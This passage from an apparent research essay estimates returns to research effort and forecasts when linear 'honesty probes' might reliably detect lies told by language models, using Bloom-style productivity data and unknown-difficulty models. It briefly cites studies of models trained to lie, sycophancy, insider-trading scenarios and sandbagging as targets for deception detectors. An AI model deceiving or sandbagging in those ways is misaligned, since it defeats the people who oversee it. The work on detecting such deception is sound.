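The critics also questioned the count of chip researchers. Many of the companies in the data do a lot of research that has nothing to do with packing more transistors onto a chip. Three of the biggest contributors in 2014, Qualcomm, Broadcom and Nvidia, design chips but leave the manufacturing to others. Guzey and colleagues went through four adjustments:

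| Adjustment | Remaining rise in researchers |
|---|---|
| Original estimate | 18-fold |
| Leave out research unrelated to semiconductors | 8-fold |
| Assume half the remaining work serves other uses, such as sensors | 4-fold |
| Assume talented people left for software, cutting ideas per person to a quarter | None |
| Assume older companies make it twice as hard to produce and apply ideas | Fall by half |

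Bloom's team had published the 8-fold figure as an alternative. The other three steps are assumptions, and Guzey and colleagues say they don't believe the number of researchers needed really stayed constant. They argue that several plausible corrections together could remove the effect.

Leaving out irrelevant research also raises r. For chips, r is about 7 if the number of researchers rose 8-fold, and about 11 if it rose 4-fold. The count is therefore very uncertain even for an industry with a clear target and decades of company accounts.

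The sharpest criticism concerns total factor productivity, which fell by about 2% in the United States between 1973 and 1982. In the same years the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose by 16% and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. Italy's total factor productivity was lower in 2019 than in 1970, although income per person had doubled. Guzey and colleagues conclude that economists should never use this statistic to measure innovation.

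Bloom and colleagues replied in September 2021, and the critics published the reply with their own essay. Bloom and colleagues argued that ideas have no natural unit, so they had asked in their paper whether exponential growth was getting harder to achieve. If even linear growth takes exponentially more research, exponential growth must be getting harder. They also asked whether anyone believed that the same number of equally good researchers had worked on Moore's law in 1975 and in 2005.

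That defends the general direction well, and What's New Under the Sun makes a related argument about size. For chip researchers to have stayed equally productive, the share of their work aimed at transistor density would have had to fall from 100% in 1970 to about 5% in 2015. Several smaller errors could together have the same effect, but they would all have to be in the same direction.

The reply is much less useful to someone who wants to apply a figure from another field to alignment. If analysts chose the scale separately for each case, the falls in medicine and chips aren't comparable, and there is no good reason to average them.

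Some critics accept the pattern but reject the explanation. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* agrees that research investment has grown quickly without faster economic growth, but attributes this to something other than a shortage of ideas. Guzey and colleagues suggest that scientific institutions may have become worse. The cause affects whether the result applies to a new field. A subproblem with 20 people might escape a slowdown caused by large, old institutions, at least for a while, but probably not one caused by easy discoveries running out.

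### Whether researchers explain American productivity

The re-analysis by Erdil and colleagues gives a more basic reason to doubt the figure of 0.32. In the same American data, the number of researchers and productivity rose so closely together, with a correlation of 0.974, that λ and β are hard to estimate separately from the 66 yearly changes.

The best fit gave a λ of 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82, and a β of 5.42 with a standard error of 2.51. In 100 repeats of the fit on resampled data, λ came out negative six times, which would mean that adding researchers slows progress. A formal test gave a p-value of 0.13, which was too high to rule out an effect of zero. If the number of researchers had no effect, chance would produce a fit at least this good about 13% of the time.

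Their estimate of r was 0.25, a little below the original. Among the repeated fits with a positive λ, its standard error was only about 0.06. So the American record gives a fairly precise r, but only if we already assume that these researchers drove productivity. Erdil and colleagues think a similar criticism applies to the other cases in the original study.

This doesn't mean research is useless, because the input series may be a poor measure of the work that mattered. Bloom's team calculated it by dividing investment in intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college, but graduates in 1949 were not much like graduates in 2015.

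Erdil and colleagues cite two reviews by Neves and Sequeira that pool many estimates. One found that returns diminish weakly as the stock of ideas grows. The other found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research input, which suggests that λ is well below 1.

### Chess engines and other software

Software is a closer comparison to honesty probes than corn is. In all the cases below, performance means efficiency, which is how much less computing, running time or data a program needs to reach the same result.

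For the chess engine Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues converted each version's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, into an equivalent saving in computing. They counted a gain of about 99 points as halving the computing needed. They measured research input by the number of tests run each day on Fishtest, the engine's main testing platform. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, which gives the simple ratio of 2.4. The more careful estimate of 0.83 has a standard error of 0.15.

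The strongest single estimate in the software record is a λ of 0.39, with a p-value of 0.004 for the hypothesis that testing had no effect. The researchers also fitted two models to the first 80% of the data, one with an effect of testing and one without. The model with the effect assigned the remaining data about 16 times the probability that the other model did. They still call the evidence weaker than they would like, partly because contributors may test more when progress looks promising.

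Another drawback of using Stockfish to count labor is that its research input is measured in tests, which are mostly computer time. If ten contributors each run twice as many tests, the measured input doubles while the number of people stays the same. The value of 0.83 therefore describes returns to experiments, not how much faster the engine would have improved with more programmers.

For the other four cases, Erdil and colleagues did count people, using the number of different authors with papers on each subject in OpenAlex. For computer vision, they counted only papers also labeled "deep learning". Reinforcement learning trains a system through trial, error and reward. SAT solvers look for a way to make a logical formula true, and linear programming finds the best solution under a set of linear constraints.

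| Field | Period | Time for efficiency to double | Implied growth in authors per year | Median r | Central 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 89% | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 58% | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 9% | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 8% | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

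The figures in the column on growth in authors are inferred from the published efficiency gains and simple ratios. This growth explains most of the difference between the medians. Computer vision improved much faster than SAT solving but has a lower r, because its workforce was nearly doubling every year while the number of SAT researchers barely grew.

Each row is based on one average rate of progress, and some of those averages are very rough. Erdil and colleagues got the two-year doubling time for SAT solvers by combining the two-year doubling of Moore's law with a statement in another paper's abstract that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware. A reader who sees only the r of 3.5 and its interval could easily mistake it for a careful measurement.

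The intervals also assume that the author counts measure the right labor. In computer vision, many people counted as joining deep learning in the 2010s must already have worked on vision with older methods. Counting them from the start would make r higher, while including computing would probably make it lower. If computing were given 30% of the weight and had grown twice as fast as the number of authors, the simple ratio for computer vision would fall from 1.45 to about 1.1. These two corrections alone could move the estimate across much of its published range.

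### Besiroglu's study of benchmarks

Besiroglu had looked at machine learning in more detail in a 2020 master's thesis. It covers 93 benchmarks, standard tests for comparing methods, in computer vision, language processing and machine learning on graphs. According to What's New Under the Sun, 56 of the benchmarks concern vision, and the thesis measures research effort by counting the different authors who publish on each topic, using data from arXiv and the Web of Science, a publication database.

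In computer vision, the number of researchers rose about tenfold with no visible speed-up in progress, and the pattern was similar in the other two areas. Besiroglu estimated that research productivity fell by between 4% and 26% a year. As a rough check, if the number of researchers grows tenfold over ten years and the rate of progress stays the same, productivity falls by about 21% a year, which is within that range.

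The decline reflects two opposing effects. Researchers can build on earlier results, but a larger workforce also duplicates more work, and in a crowded field the losses from duplication can exceed the gains from earlier results.

These results are compatible with the r of 1.4 for computer vision. Research productivity is the speed of progress per researcher, and it fell because the field grew enormously while progress did not speed up. An r above 1 means that performance still grew faster than the number of researchers.

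More recent evidence is indirect. *Are new ideas in AI getting harder to find* (2024) reports that the average number of authors and of citations per AI paper rose between 1983 and 2023. Similar trends appeared earlier in mathematics and economics. Teams may have grown because each advance took more work, but author lists can also grow because crediting practices change, so we can't use these trends to estimate a new value of r.

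The figures for the four author-based fields all stop by 2022, before AI agents did much research. Anyone who uses one of them to forecast 2027 is assuming that the relationship between the number of researchers and progress still holds when AI agents do some of the work.

### Which record to borrow from

Suppose we want the error of honesty probes to halve every year. On a steady path, the staff has to grow at that rate of improvement divided by r:

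| Borrowed from | r | Staff growth needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| US productivity | 0.32 | Almost ninefold |
| Stockfish | 0.83 | 2.3-fold |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 90% |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 62% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 55% |
| SAT solvers | 3.5 | 22% |
| Chips | 5.2 | 14% |

If labor on probes grows by 21% a year, the rate in McAleese's count of the whole technical field, that pace of progress would be possible only if probes followed the record of chips. The record of SAT solvers falls just short. If labor keeps doubling every year, the pace would be possible on any record from linear programming down. On the record of the US economy, it would be hopeless in either case.

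The most useful features for choosing among these cases seem to be how old the field is, how clear its target is, and how people counted the input.

Computer vision and reinforcement learning are the closest matches to honesty probes in age, since research on probes goes back only to about 2022 and both of those records cover the early years of a new approach. Roland Wagner-Döbler, who studied returns to scientific effort, found that young and mature fields follow different curves. If that applies here, a value from linear programming or corn would be misleading for probes even with perfect data. A value from early computer vision would stop being right once probing matured, and nobody can predict when that would happen.

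The type of input also favors computer vision and reinforcement learning as comparisons. Anyone tracking honesty probes will mostly have papers and author lists, which Erdil and colleagues used for those two fields. A value based on company spending or test games measures something different. With the same kind of data, some errors, such as counting a student with one paper as a full researcher, at least affect both sides of the comparison.

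The software cases all have clearer targets than alignment subproblems such as honesty probing, which has no agreed labels. A chess engine wins or loses, and a computer can check a SAT solver's solution almost instantly. Image benchmarks contain mistakes, but people mostly agree on whether a picture shows a dog.

Medicine is closer in this respect. According to Guzey and colleagues, Bloom's team began with the overall death rate for breast cancer and was surprised that it had risen between 1975 and the early 1990s. The team thought more people were surviving other diseases long enough to get cancer, so it switched to the death rate among patients. For heart disease it kept the overall rate, because much of the improvement came from fewer people falling ill. Each choice has a sensible reason, but the team could see how it would change the numbers. Researchers who remove disputed lies from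 a test set are in a similar position, and two careful teams could get quite different rates of progress.

Unlike in the software cases, yields in agriculture would fall if research stopped, because weeds and pests develop resistance. Guzey and colleagues argue that agricultural researchers may have been more productive than they appear from yields, because much of their work only prevented losses. If each new generation of language models makes existing probes less reliable, people who work on probes will also be more productive than they appear from measured progress. An r taken from chess would then be too optimistic, because the rules of chess don't change.

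I think the software record shows that the difference between efficiency and accuracy is the largest obstacle to borrowing estimates from other fields. A value of 1.4 for computer vision means that researchers learned to reach the same accuracy with less computing. Honesty probes already take little computing to run, but they need to become more accurate. Suppose, for illustration, that a field could trade every tenfold gain in efficiency for a halving of its error. An r of 1.4 would then become about 0.43 on the error scale, and halving the error every year would require a fivefold increase in staff each year, compared with the 62% increase in the table.

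Computer vision and reinforcement learning are still the best available starting points, but their published 90% intervals are too narrow for this use because they don't cover the change of scale, the unclear target or the losses to new models. All three are more likely to lower r than to raise it. For probes, a range of about 0.3 to 2.5, with values below 1 at least as likely as values above it, would be easier to defend than 0.8 to 2.4. This range depends on a judgment about how well the cases match, and another analyst could reasonably weigh them differently.

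### Fields that left no record

All of these cases are in the record because somebody could find data on them, as Bloom and colleagues acknowledged. Besides the price of light, they considered the internal combustion engine, the speed of air travel, solar panels and human genome sequencing, but couldn't match the research to the progress to their satisfaction. Sequencing was hard to match partly because better chips had made it cheaper.

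Some of the omissions could matter a lot. Airliners today fly about as fast as those of the 1960s, despite decades of aerospace research. Most of that research had other aims, such as saving fuel, so it is hard to construct a fair input series for speed. Such a series would probably show very low returns. When people stop making progress on a problem, they also tend to stop collecting clean data on it.

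The software record has the same bias. Erdil and colleagues needed existing studies of how fast each field had improved, and people seldom write such studies about programs that didn't improve. The computer vision record also starts at a favorable date, 2012, when a deep neural network won the field's best-known image recognition contest by a wide margin. A record that began in 1990 would include two decades of slower progress by people who couldn't have known which approach would work. Research on probes could now be entering a similar period of faster progress, or could still be decades away from one.

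Abandoned fields are missing from the record. Suppose 20 research topics each receive 30 person-years. Five improve steadily, attract benchmarks and end up in a study with an average r of 1.4. The other 15 make no progress (r = 0), and researchers abandon them. The average over all 20 topics is 0.35, but a forecaster who consults the study will find 1.4. The average of 0.35 would also be a bad forecast for any single topic, since none of the 20 had an r near it.

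This bias could still affect honesty probes, even though they have shown some progress, such as the gain between June and October 2026. That progress separates them from topics that never got started, but they could still belong with topics that improved for a few years on easy cases and then stopped. Those topics are especially likely to be missing from the record, because it is hard to fit a trend to a short series and nobody has much reason to extend it.

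A fairer reference class would begin with a list of topics made before anyone knew how they would turn out, such as the 2025 edition of the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety. Someone could set a performance target for each of its agendas now, then check in 2028 and 2030 which targets researchers had reached, counting abandoned agendas as failures. The list would still omit topics that people gave up before 2025, but it would include later failures, unlike the records from chips, chess and computer vision.

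## Forecasting from effort when difficulty is unknown

Judging from the records of other fields, r for honesty probes could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 2.5, which is too wide a range for a useful forecast. A forecaster can also start from the simpler fact that people have worked on the problem for a while and haven't solved it. Cotton-Barratt built a model for this situation in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, a 2014 essay on the website of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The model is meant for problems like fusion power or the Goldbach conjecture, whose difficulty nobody can estimate to within a factor of ten.

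### A threshold of unknown size

In this model, a problem stays completely unsolved until people have spent D units of resources on it, and is completely solved from then on. D is the problem's difficulty, measured here in person-years. Someone with no idea of its size could reasonably give every doubling of D the same probability, so that D is as likely to lie between 10 and 20 as between 1,000 and 2,000. This is a log-uniform distribution. It needs a lower bound x and an upper bound y, because infinitely many doublings can't have equal shares of a total of 100%. The chance that z person-years are enough is then:

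ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

If x is 1 and y is 10,000, the range spans four factors of ten, and each gets 25% of the probability. The chance of success within the first 50 person-years is 42%.

Once people have spent z without success, D must be greater than z. The chance of success by the time the total reaches z′ is the share of the remaining probability that lies between z and z′:

[ln(z′/x) − ln(z/x)] / [ln(y/x) − ln(z/x)] = ln(z′/z) / ln(y/z)

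The lower bound cancels out, so a forecaster doesn't have to decide how easy the problem might have been, but they still have to choose the upper bound.

The transfer target for honesty probes (catching 90% of unfamiliar kinds of lies at a 1% false positive rate) suits this model fairly well, because a probe either meets it or doesn't. The earlier counts give 11 to 84 person-years of labor so far. If z is 50 and y is 10,000, which is about 17 years of work by everyone on McAleese's list of technical safety staff, the chance of meeting the target by 200 total person-years is ln(4)/ln(200), or 26%.

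The table shows how the chance of success from another 150 person-years depends on both guesses:

| Person-years spent so far (z) | y = 1,000 | y = 10,000 | y = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 60% | 39% | 29% |
| 30 | 51% | 31% | 22% |
| 50 | 46% | 26% | 18% |
| 84 | 41% | 21% | 14% |
| 200 | 35% | 14% | 9% |

Undercounting past labor makes the forecast too optimistic. If AI companies have secretly spent another 150 person-years on the problem without solving it, the true total is 200, and the next 150 person-years have a 14% chance of solving it instead of 26%.

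How long those 150 person-years take depends on the number of people:

| Current labor (FTEs) | Constant | Growing 21% a year | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 years | 2.4 years | 1.6 years |
| 20 | 7.5 years | 4.7 years | 2.6 years |
| 10 | 15 years | 7.1 years | 3.5 years |

A flow of 50 FTEs is the highest figure that Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety gives for all work on lie detection in 2025. The combined estimate for honesty probes that year was 4 to 29 FTEs, so "a 26% chance within three years" is optimistic about the labor supply. With 20 people and no growth, reaching a 26% chance would take seven and a half years.

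The point at which success becomes more likely than not is even less certain. In this model it is the square root of z × y, or about 710 person-years, which a constant staff of 50 would reach in 13 years. They would need 3.5 years if y were 1,000 and 44 years if it were 100,000. A wrong guess about the upper bound therefore causes a moderate error in a short-term probability but can move the median date by decades.

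### A distribution with no upper bound

A forecaster who can't defend any upper bound could use a Pareto distribution, which has none. The chance of success between z and z′ is then:

1 − (z/z′)^α

A smaller shape parameter α (alpha) means a harder problem, with extreme difficulty more likely. If α is 1, increasing effort from 50 to 200 person-years gives a 75% chance of success. If α is 0.5, the chance is 50%. The log-uniform answer of 26% corresponds to an α of about 0.22.

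*Predicting AGI* (Fallenstein and Mennen, 2013) applies this distribution to artificial general intelligence (AGI). It derives the distribution in three ways, one of which treats the problem as having a constant but unknown chance of being solved at each moment. The paper predicts when researchers will have a clear idea of how much work remains, not when AGI will arrive, as explained in *New Paper*, a notice from MIRI, the research institute where Fallenstein was an associate. Fallenstein and Mennen compare this to a plane that starts taxiing to the runway some time before it takes off.

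That would be a sensible event to forecast for honesty probes too. Researchers can't yet tell whether reaching the transfer target needs only one good dataset or a method nobody has thought of. Once they can, they should forecast from the remaining work and largely ignore past effort.

Under the Pareto distribution, the next doubling of total labor has the same chance of success however many doublings have failed, while under the log-uniform distribution the chance rises with each failure. With the upper bound y at 10,000 person-years, the log-uniform chance is 13% at 50 person-years, 30% at 1,000 and 100% at 5,000. That makes sense only if there are good reasons to believe that 10,000 person-years would definitely be enough, and I don't know of any for honesty probes. This matters little for the next few years, because the stock of labor is far below the bound.

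Cotton-Barratt finds the upper bound easier to think about than α, which has no obvious everyday meaning. One could estimate α from a broad set of solved problems, but this would leave out the unsolved ones.

### Laplace's rule and the choice of trial

Laplace's rule of succession is a much older method for forecasting events that have never happened. It treats the past as a series of trials, each with the same unknown chance of success, and assumes that every value of that chance was equally likely before the first trial. If all n trials so far have failed, the next has a 1/(n + 2) chance of success.

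The rule's answer depends on what you choose to count as one trial. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) gives the example of two seismologists who have seen no earthquake in ten years. One treats the decade as a single trial and calculates a 67% chance that the next decade will be quiet too. The other treats each year as a trial and gets 52%. They have the same data, but without noticing, the first assumed a 50% chance of an earthquake in the first decade, and the second assumed a 50% chance in the first year alone.

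The same thing happens with honesty probes:

| One trial | Failures so far | Trials to come | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 person-years | 1 | 3 | 60% |
| 10 person-years | 5 | 15 | 71% |
| 1 person-year | 50 | 150 | 75% |
| A doubling of total labor | 5 | 2 | 25% |

(The last row starts counting at about 1.6 person-years, which is five doublings below 50.)

Sevilla and Erdil fix the problem in the first three rows. Their formula puts the chance of no success at 1/(1 + t/T), where T is the effort so far and t is the effort to come. For probes that is 1/(1 + 150/50), or 25%, so the chance of success is 75% however finely one divides the labor. The formula is the same as the Pareto distribution with α = 1. They warn that it overestimates the chance of success when there were good reasons from the start to expect a long wait and the record is still short.

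That warning applies here. A Pareto distribution with α at 1, starting from one person-year, gives a 98% chance that somebody would have met the transfer target within the first 50 person-years, but nobody did. The log-uniform distribution from 1 to 10,000 gave a 42% chance, so the failure so far is about 29 times as probable under it. A forecaster who began with equal confidence in the two distributions should now give the Pareto version only about 3% of the weight. The combined forecast is 28%, close to the 26% from the log-uniform distribution alone.

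### Semi-informative priors

In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson adapted Laplace's rule to forecast AGI. Under the original rule, with each year as one trial, the researchers who founded the field in 1956 should have expected a 50% chance of AGI in their first year and 91% within ten years. With two-year trials, the ten-year figure would have been 83%, and with monthly trials, 99%. Davidson objects that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, and people knew this before AI research began.

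Davidson's version has four inputs. The first-trial probability is the chance that the first trial succeeds. The number of virtual successes controls how quickly failures lower that chance. The start time determines which failures count, and the trial definition says what one trial is. If the first-trial probability is 1/N, there are v virtual successes and n trials have failed, the chance for the next trial is:

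1 / (N + n/v)

For example, suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100. After 100 failures, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/200 with one virtual success, 1/110 with ten, and 1/1,100 with a tenth of one. Davidson thinks the drop with ten virtual successes is too small, since 100 failures in a row would be somewhat surprising if the chance really were 1/100. With a tenth of a virtual success, 50 failures would lower the chance to 1/600. Davidson thinks that drop is much too large, because 50 failures would not be very surprising. He prefers to use between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes.

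The forecast depends mostly on the first-trial probability. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) describes how Davidson chose it by looking at earlier ambitious technologies, inventions that transformed work, and famous mathematical conjectures. The choice of cases is subjective and greatly affects the forecast.

Davidson considered and rejected using one researcher-year, the seemingly natural choice, as the trial in a labor-based forecast. When the number of researchers grows exponentially, so does the number of trials per year, and the forecast then peaks sharply around one date. Someone who knows almost nothing about a problem shouldn't be confident that success will come after 50 years rather than 30 or 70. The forecast would also give success in the next year just as high a probability after a thousand years of growing effort and failure.

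Davidson instead defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent so far. Adding one researcher-year to a total of 50 then counts about as much as adding ten to a total of 500. Each year contains the same number of trials if labor grows at a steady percentage rate, but fewer than the year before if the number of researchers levels off.

For AGI, Davidson's central assumptions give an initial chance of about 6% that a doubling of total researcher-years succeeds. Applying that 6% to honesty probes, with one virtual success and the table's five failed doublings, gives a 9% chance of meeting the transfer target by 200 person-years. But detecting lies is presumably easier than building AGI, so 6% is probably too low. Starting from 20% instead raises the chance of meeting the target to 18%, and starting from Laplace's 50% raises it to 25%.

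The forecast also depends on when the count of labor starts. Many early probes used models that couldn't lie in very sophisticated ways, so failures from that period may be weak evidence about what researchers can do now. If labor doubled every year, about half of the 50 person-years came in the last twelve months. If we count only those 25, the log-uniform model gives a 32% chance of success in the next 150 person-years.

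### The growth model beside it

The Jones law from the earlier sections gives another forecast, in which performance improves gradually. If labor grows by 21% a year and the field is on its steady path, performance grows at r times that rate. Performance then doubles every 14.5 years using the value of r from the American economy, every 4.4 years using the value from the chess engine Stockfish, every 2.6 years using the value from computer vision, and every 1.0 years using the value from SAT solvers.

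A forecast for the transfer target also depends on how many doublings of performance are left. The most flexible FIBS probe had a median AUROC of 0.908 on trained lies. If the scores for lies and for honest answers follow normal distributions with equal variance, catching 90% of lies at a 1% false positive rate takes an AUROC of about 0.995. The error (1 − AUROC) would have to fall from 0.092 to about 0.005, which is roughly four halvings, or four doublings of performance.

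The growth model can also be restated in person-years. Davidson shows that if research doesn't suffer from duplication (λ = 1), performance is proportional to the total stock of labor raised to a fixed power. That power is the same as r. Four doublings of performance therefore multiply the required stock by 2^(4/r):

| r | Time for performance to double | Time for four doublings | Stock needed, starting from 50 person-years |
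|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 14.5 years | 58 years | 3.3 million |
| 0.83 | 4.4 years | 18 years | 1,400 |
| 1.4 | 2.6 years | 10 years | 360 |
| 3.5 | 1.0 year | 4 years | 110 |

The last column connects the two models. Someone who doesn't know r is also unsure of the problem's difficulty by several factors of ten, and Cotton-Barratt's model was made for that situation. Setting an upper bound of 10,000 person-years means assuming that r is at least 0.52. Meeting the target by 200 person-years requires r to be at least 2. If r is at least as likely to be below 1 as above it, the chance that it is 2 or more is probably below 26%, so the log-uniform forecast looks somewhat high.

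The 26% is the probability that a given amount of labor will be enough, not a forecast of when the work will be done. The growth model does give years, but it assumes that the stock of labor grows by 21% a year, the same rate as the staff. If 50 people are already at work, the stock grows much faster than that at first, and with an r of 1.4 they would reach 360 person-years in about four years instead of ten. Both models count only human labor. AI agents that did as much useful work as the people would halve the time to any given total.

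The distance to the target is also uncertain. The AUROC of 0.908 came from one set of tests, and the real curves may not be bell-shaped. If the probe always missed a few kinds of lies, it would not catch 90% of lies overall, however well it did on the rest.

### What the models leave out

The 26% forecast for honesty probes depends on a made-up upper bound, and changing that bound by a factor of ten in either direction moves the forecast to 18% or 46%. Over the central part of the range, the flat distribution should rarely differ from a more careful one by much more than a factor of 2. Such forecasts are good enough to reject claims that success is nearly certain or hopeless, but not to choose between two problems with forecasts of 20% and 30%. Cotton-Barratt argues that people who choose between problems already make such judgments implicitly, and that writing them down exposes mistakes.

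The flat distribution fails if some of the work is predictable. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a task with a repetitive part of known size that must be finished before the task can succeed. Meeting the transfer target convincingly requires a broad collection of lies with reliable labels, for several models. If building that collection takes 100 person-years regardless of progress on the probes, there is almost no chance of success by a total of 140 person-years, although the formula gives 19%.

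The problem could also be impossible, but both models assume that enough labor always succeeds eventually. Smith and colleagues treat it as an open question whether there is a common signal that appears whenever a model deceives. If there isn't, no amount of work on linear probes will meet the target. If a forecaster initially gave impossibility a 20% chance, that should rise to about 30% after 50 person-years without success, which lowers the 26% forecast to 18%. Failure is strong evidence of impossibility only if the forecaster expected quick success. In Davidson's similar calculation for AGI, 64 years of failure raised the probability of impossibility from 20% to only 23% assuming a 1/300 chance of success per year, but to 67% assuming a 1/10 chance.

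Cotton-Barratt notes that one sub-question may contain nearly all of a problem's difficulty, so that solving the others barely helps. For honesty probes, finding a signal that transfers and setting a threshold that still works on a new model are at least partly separate problems. The Apollo probe did badly on trained lies partly because its threshold didn't suit the models. If each part independently had a 26% chance of being solved, the chance of solving both would be 7%.

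That calculation is probably too pessimistic because it assumes the parts are independent. Davidson shows how strong this assumption is by applying Laplace's rule to AGI after 64 years of failure. With one part left to solve, the chance of success within 16 years is 20%. With two independent parts it is 4%, and with three it is 0.8%, even if researchers had already solved 997 others. But success on that many parts would suggest that the rest are easier than they look. When Davidson treated the number of remaining parts as uncertain and held the chance of success over the first century fixed, the forecast for the period after the first few decades changed by less than a factor of 2.

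The most serious objection is that effort is a poor substitute for looking at the results. Davidson accepts this and says that the method isn't useful when people can measure what fraction of the work they have done and how fast they are progressing. For example, forecasting the number of transistors on a chip doesn't require a semi-informative prior.

Honesty probes are an intermediate case. Progress on transfer is visible, but it is hard to say how much of the problem it solves. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B scored above 0.95 on the kind of truth they were trained on, and probes for five types of truth worked well on each other's types. But a probe trained on lies that the listener expected had an AUROC of about 0.28 on those five types, so it tended to rank true and false statements the wrong way round. The study also found that probes transferred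 better between sycophancy and other kinds of untruth in models that hadn't been post-trained. If post-training separates these signals, changes in how companies train their models could undo some of the progress.

*Rift* reports perfect transfer among lies about geography, science and history. But each subject had only 12 facts, and the lies shared a template, so the probe may have learned the template rather than anything about deception. The paper leaves a test across different formats to later work. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) uses a design closer to the target, training probes on role-playing and testing them on two insider-trading scenarios and on sandbagging. However, it scores them by AUROC, which doesn't show whether a threshold chosen in advance would still work on the new tests.

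If the gain of 1.4 halvings between June and October 2026 came entirely from better probes, and progress continued at the same pace, the remaining four halvings would take about a year. The effort-based forecasts would then be far too pessimistic. But easier test cases may explain some of the gain. Repeating the October tests on new models with the same probes and thresholds would help a forecaster more than a better estimate of z.

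### Do problems differ much in tractability?

A related debate is whether difficulty is worth estimating at all. EA Forum's *Tractability*, a reference entry on an online forum about effective giving, defines tractability as how far a given increase in resources would solve a problem. This differs from whether researchers can reach a target with the effort they expect to have. The entry cites Thomas Kwa's 2022 argument that the tractability of most problems falls within a 100-fold range.

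The argument starts from a problem with a 10% chance of being solved by one doubling of resources. If a problem were ten times as tractable, the next doubling would almost certainly solve it, and such problems are rare. A problem a tenth as tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, for the same 10% chance. With that much, people would probably have a better chance than that on most problems that have a solution.

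This conclusion follows almost automatically from the log-uniform model. The chance that the next doubling succeeds is ln(2)/ln(y/z), which is 13% for honesty probes. It would be only 1% if the upper bound were about 10^30 times the effort so far, and nobody is that uncertain about a research problem. Critics can fairly object that the argument assumes most of its conclusion. The model assigns equal probability to each doubling to represent ignorance, and someone who knows how the problem works needn't do the same.

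Covid vaccines are a counterexample. When the disease appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it. Increasing spending from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, since neither sum could pay for vaccinating billions of people, but going from $100 billion to $200 billion could have made a real difference. Past effort can also be a reason to expect less progress. A student who has spent 100 hours trying every known technique on a mathematics problem may have much less than a 10% chance of solving it in the next 100, unless there is new material to learn.

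Mathematics has also supplied evidence for equal returns to each doubling of effort. Returns would follow this pattern if a constant share of open conjectures were proved each year while the number of mathematicians grew exponentially. *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (2012) examined how long proofs had taken and couldn't reject a constant rate of 1% a year, which implies an average wait of 100 years. But it concluded that there were too few data for a meaningful answer, and that growth in the number of mathematicians hid the true distribution. The data also predate AI proofs of open conjectures, so the 100-year figure is of little use for forecasting now.

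Logarithmic returns are better supported for a whole field than for any one problem in it. Cotton-Barratt argues that if a field contains many problems whose difficulties span several orders of magnitude, each doubling of resources should solve a similar number of them. This fits the record of new drug approvals in the United States, which rose roughly linearly while research spending grew exponentially. The pattern is less reliable at the beginning and end of a field. Cotton-Barratt cites Wagner-Döbler's finding that the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with its square root in young ones. If that pattern holds, quadrupling the labor in a young field would double the important results.

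Lie detection may be better modeled as many small problems than as one problem with a single threshold, because Hopkins and colleagues' results suggest that each kind of lie needs its own detector. Cotton-Barratt simulated 100 problems, each 5% harder than the one before, with researchers working on all the unsolved ones at once. They had solved 58 after 1,000 units of work and 81 after 2,000. Researchers in such a field would report steady successes for years, but a company that needed to catch nearly every kind of lie would still have to wait until they could detect the hardest ones.

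### Expert forecasts

There don't seem to be any published expert forecasts for the transfer target or for similarly precise alignment milestones. The nearest is probably Amodei's bet that a reliable "MRI for AI" will arrive between 2030 and 2035. The log-uniform model gives even odds of reaching the transfer target by about 2040 with a constant 50 FTEs, or by about 2033 with 21% growth. Amodei was forecasting a much broader and vaguer ability, so his dates and the model's can't confirm or contradict each other.

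Forecasts of AI capabilities are far more common, and people can check them afterwards. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* discusses one for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, where the best score had been 72%. Some forecasters predicted about 90%, reasoning that scores climb quickly once a benchmark is on the steep part of its curve. The result was closer to 80%. Epoch AI's reviewer found the miss slightly puzzling, because the reasoning still seemed broadly right, and thought it might have been chance.

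Those forecasters had a fixed test and a recent score to extrapolate from. Forecasters of honesty probes have neither for the transfer target, so their errors are likely to be larger. Their forecasts would still be useful alongside the effort-based models, especially if the organizers published the test in advance and asked for the probability of reaching the target by 2028 and by 2030.
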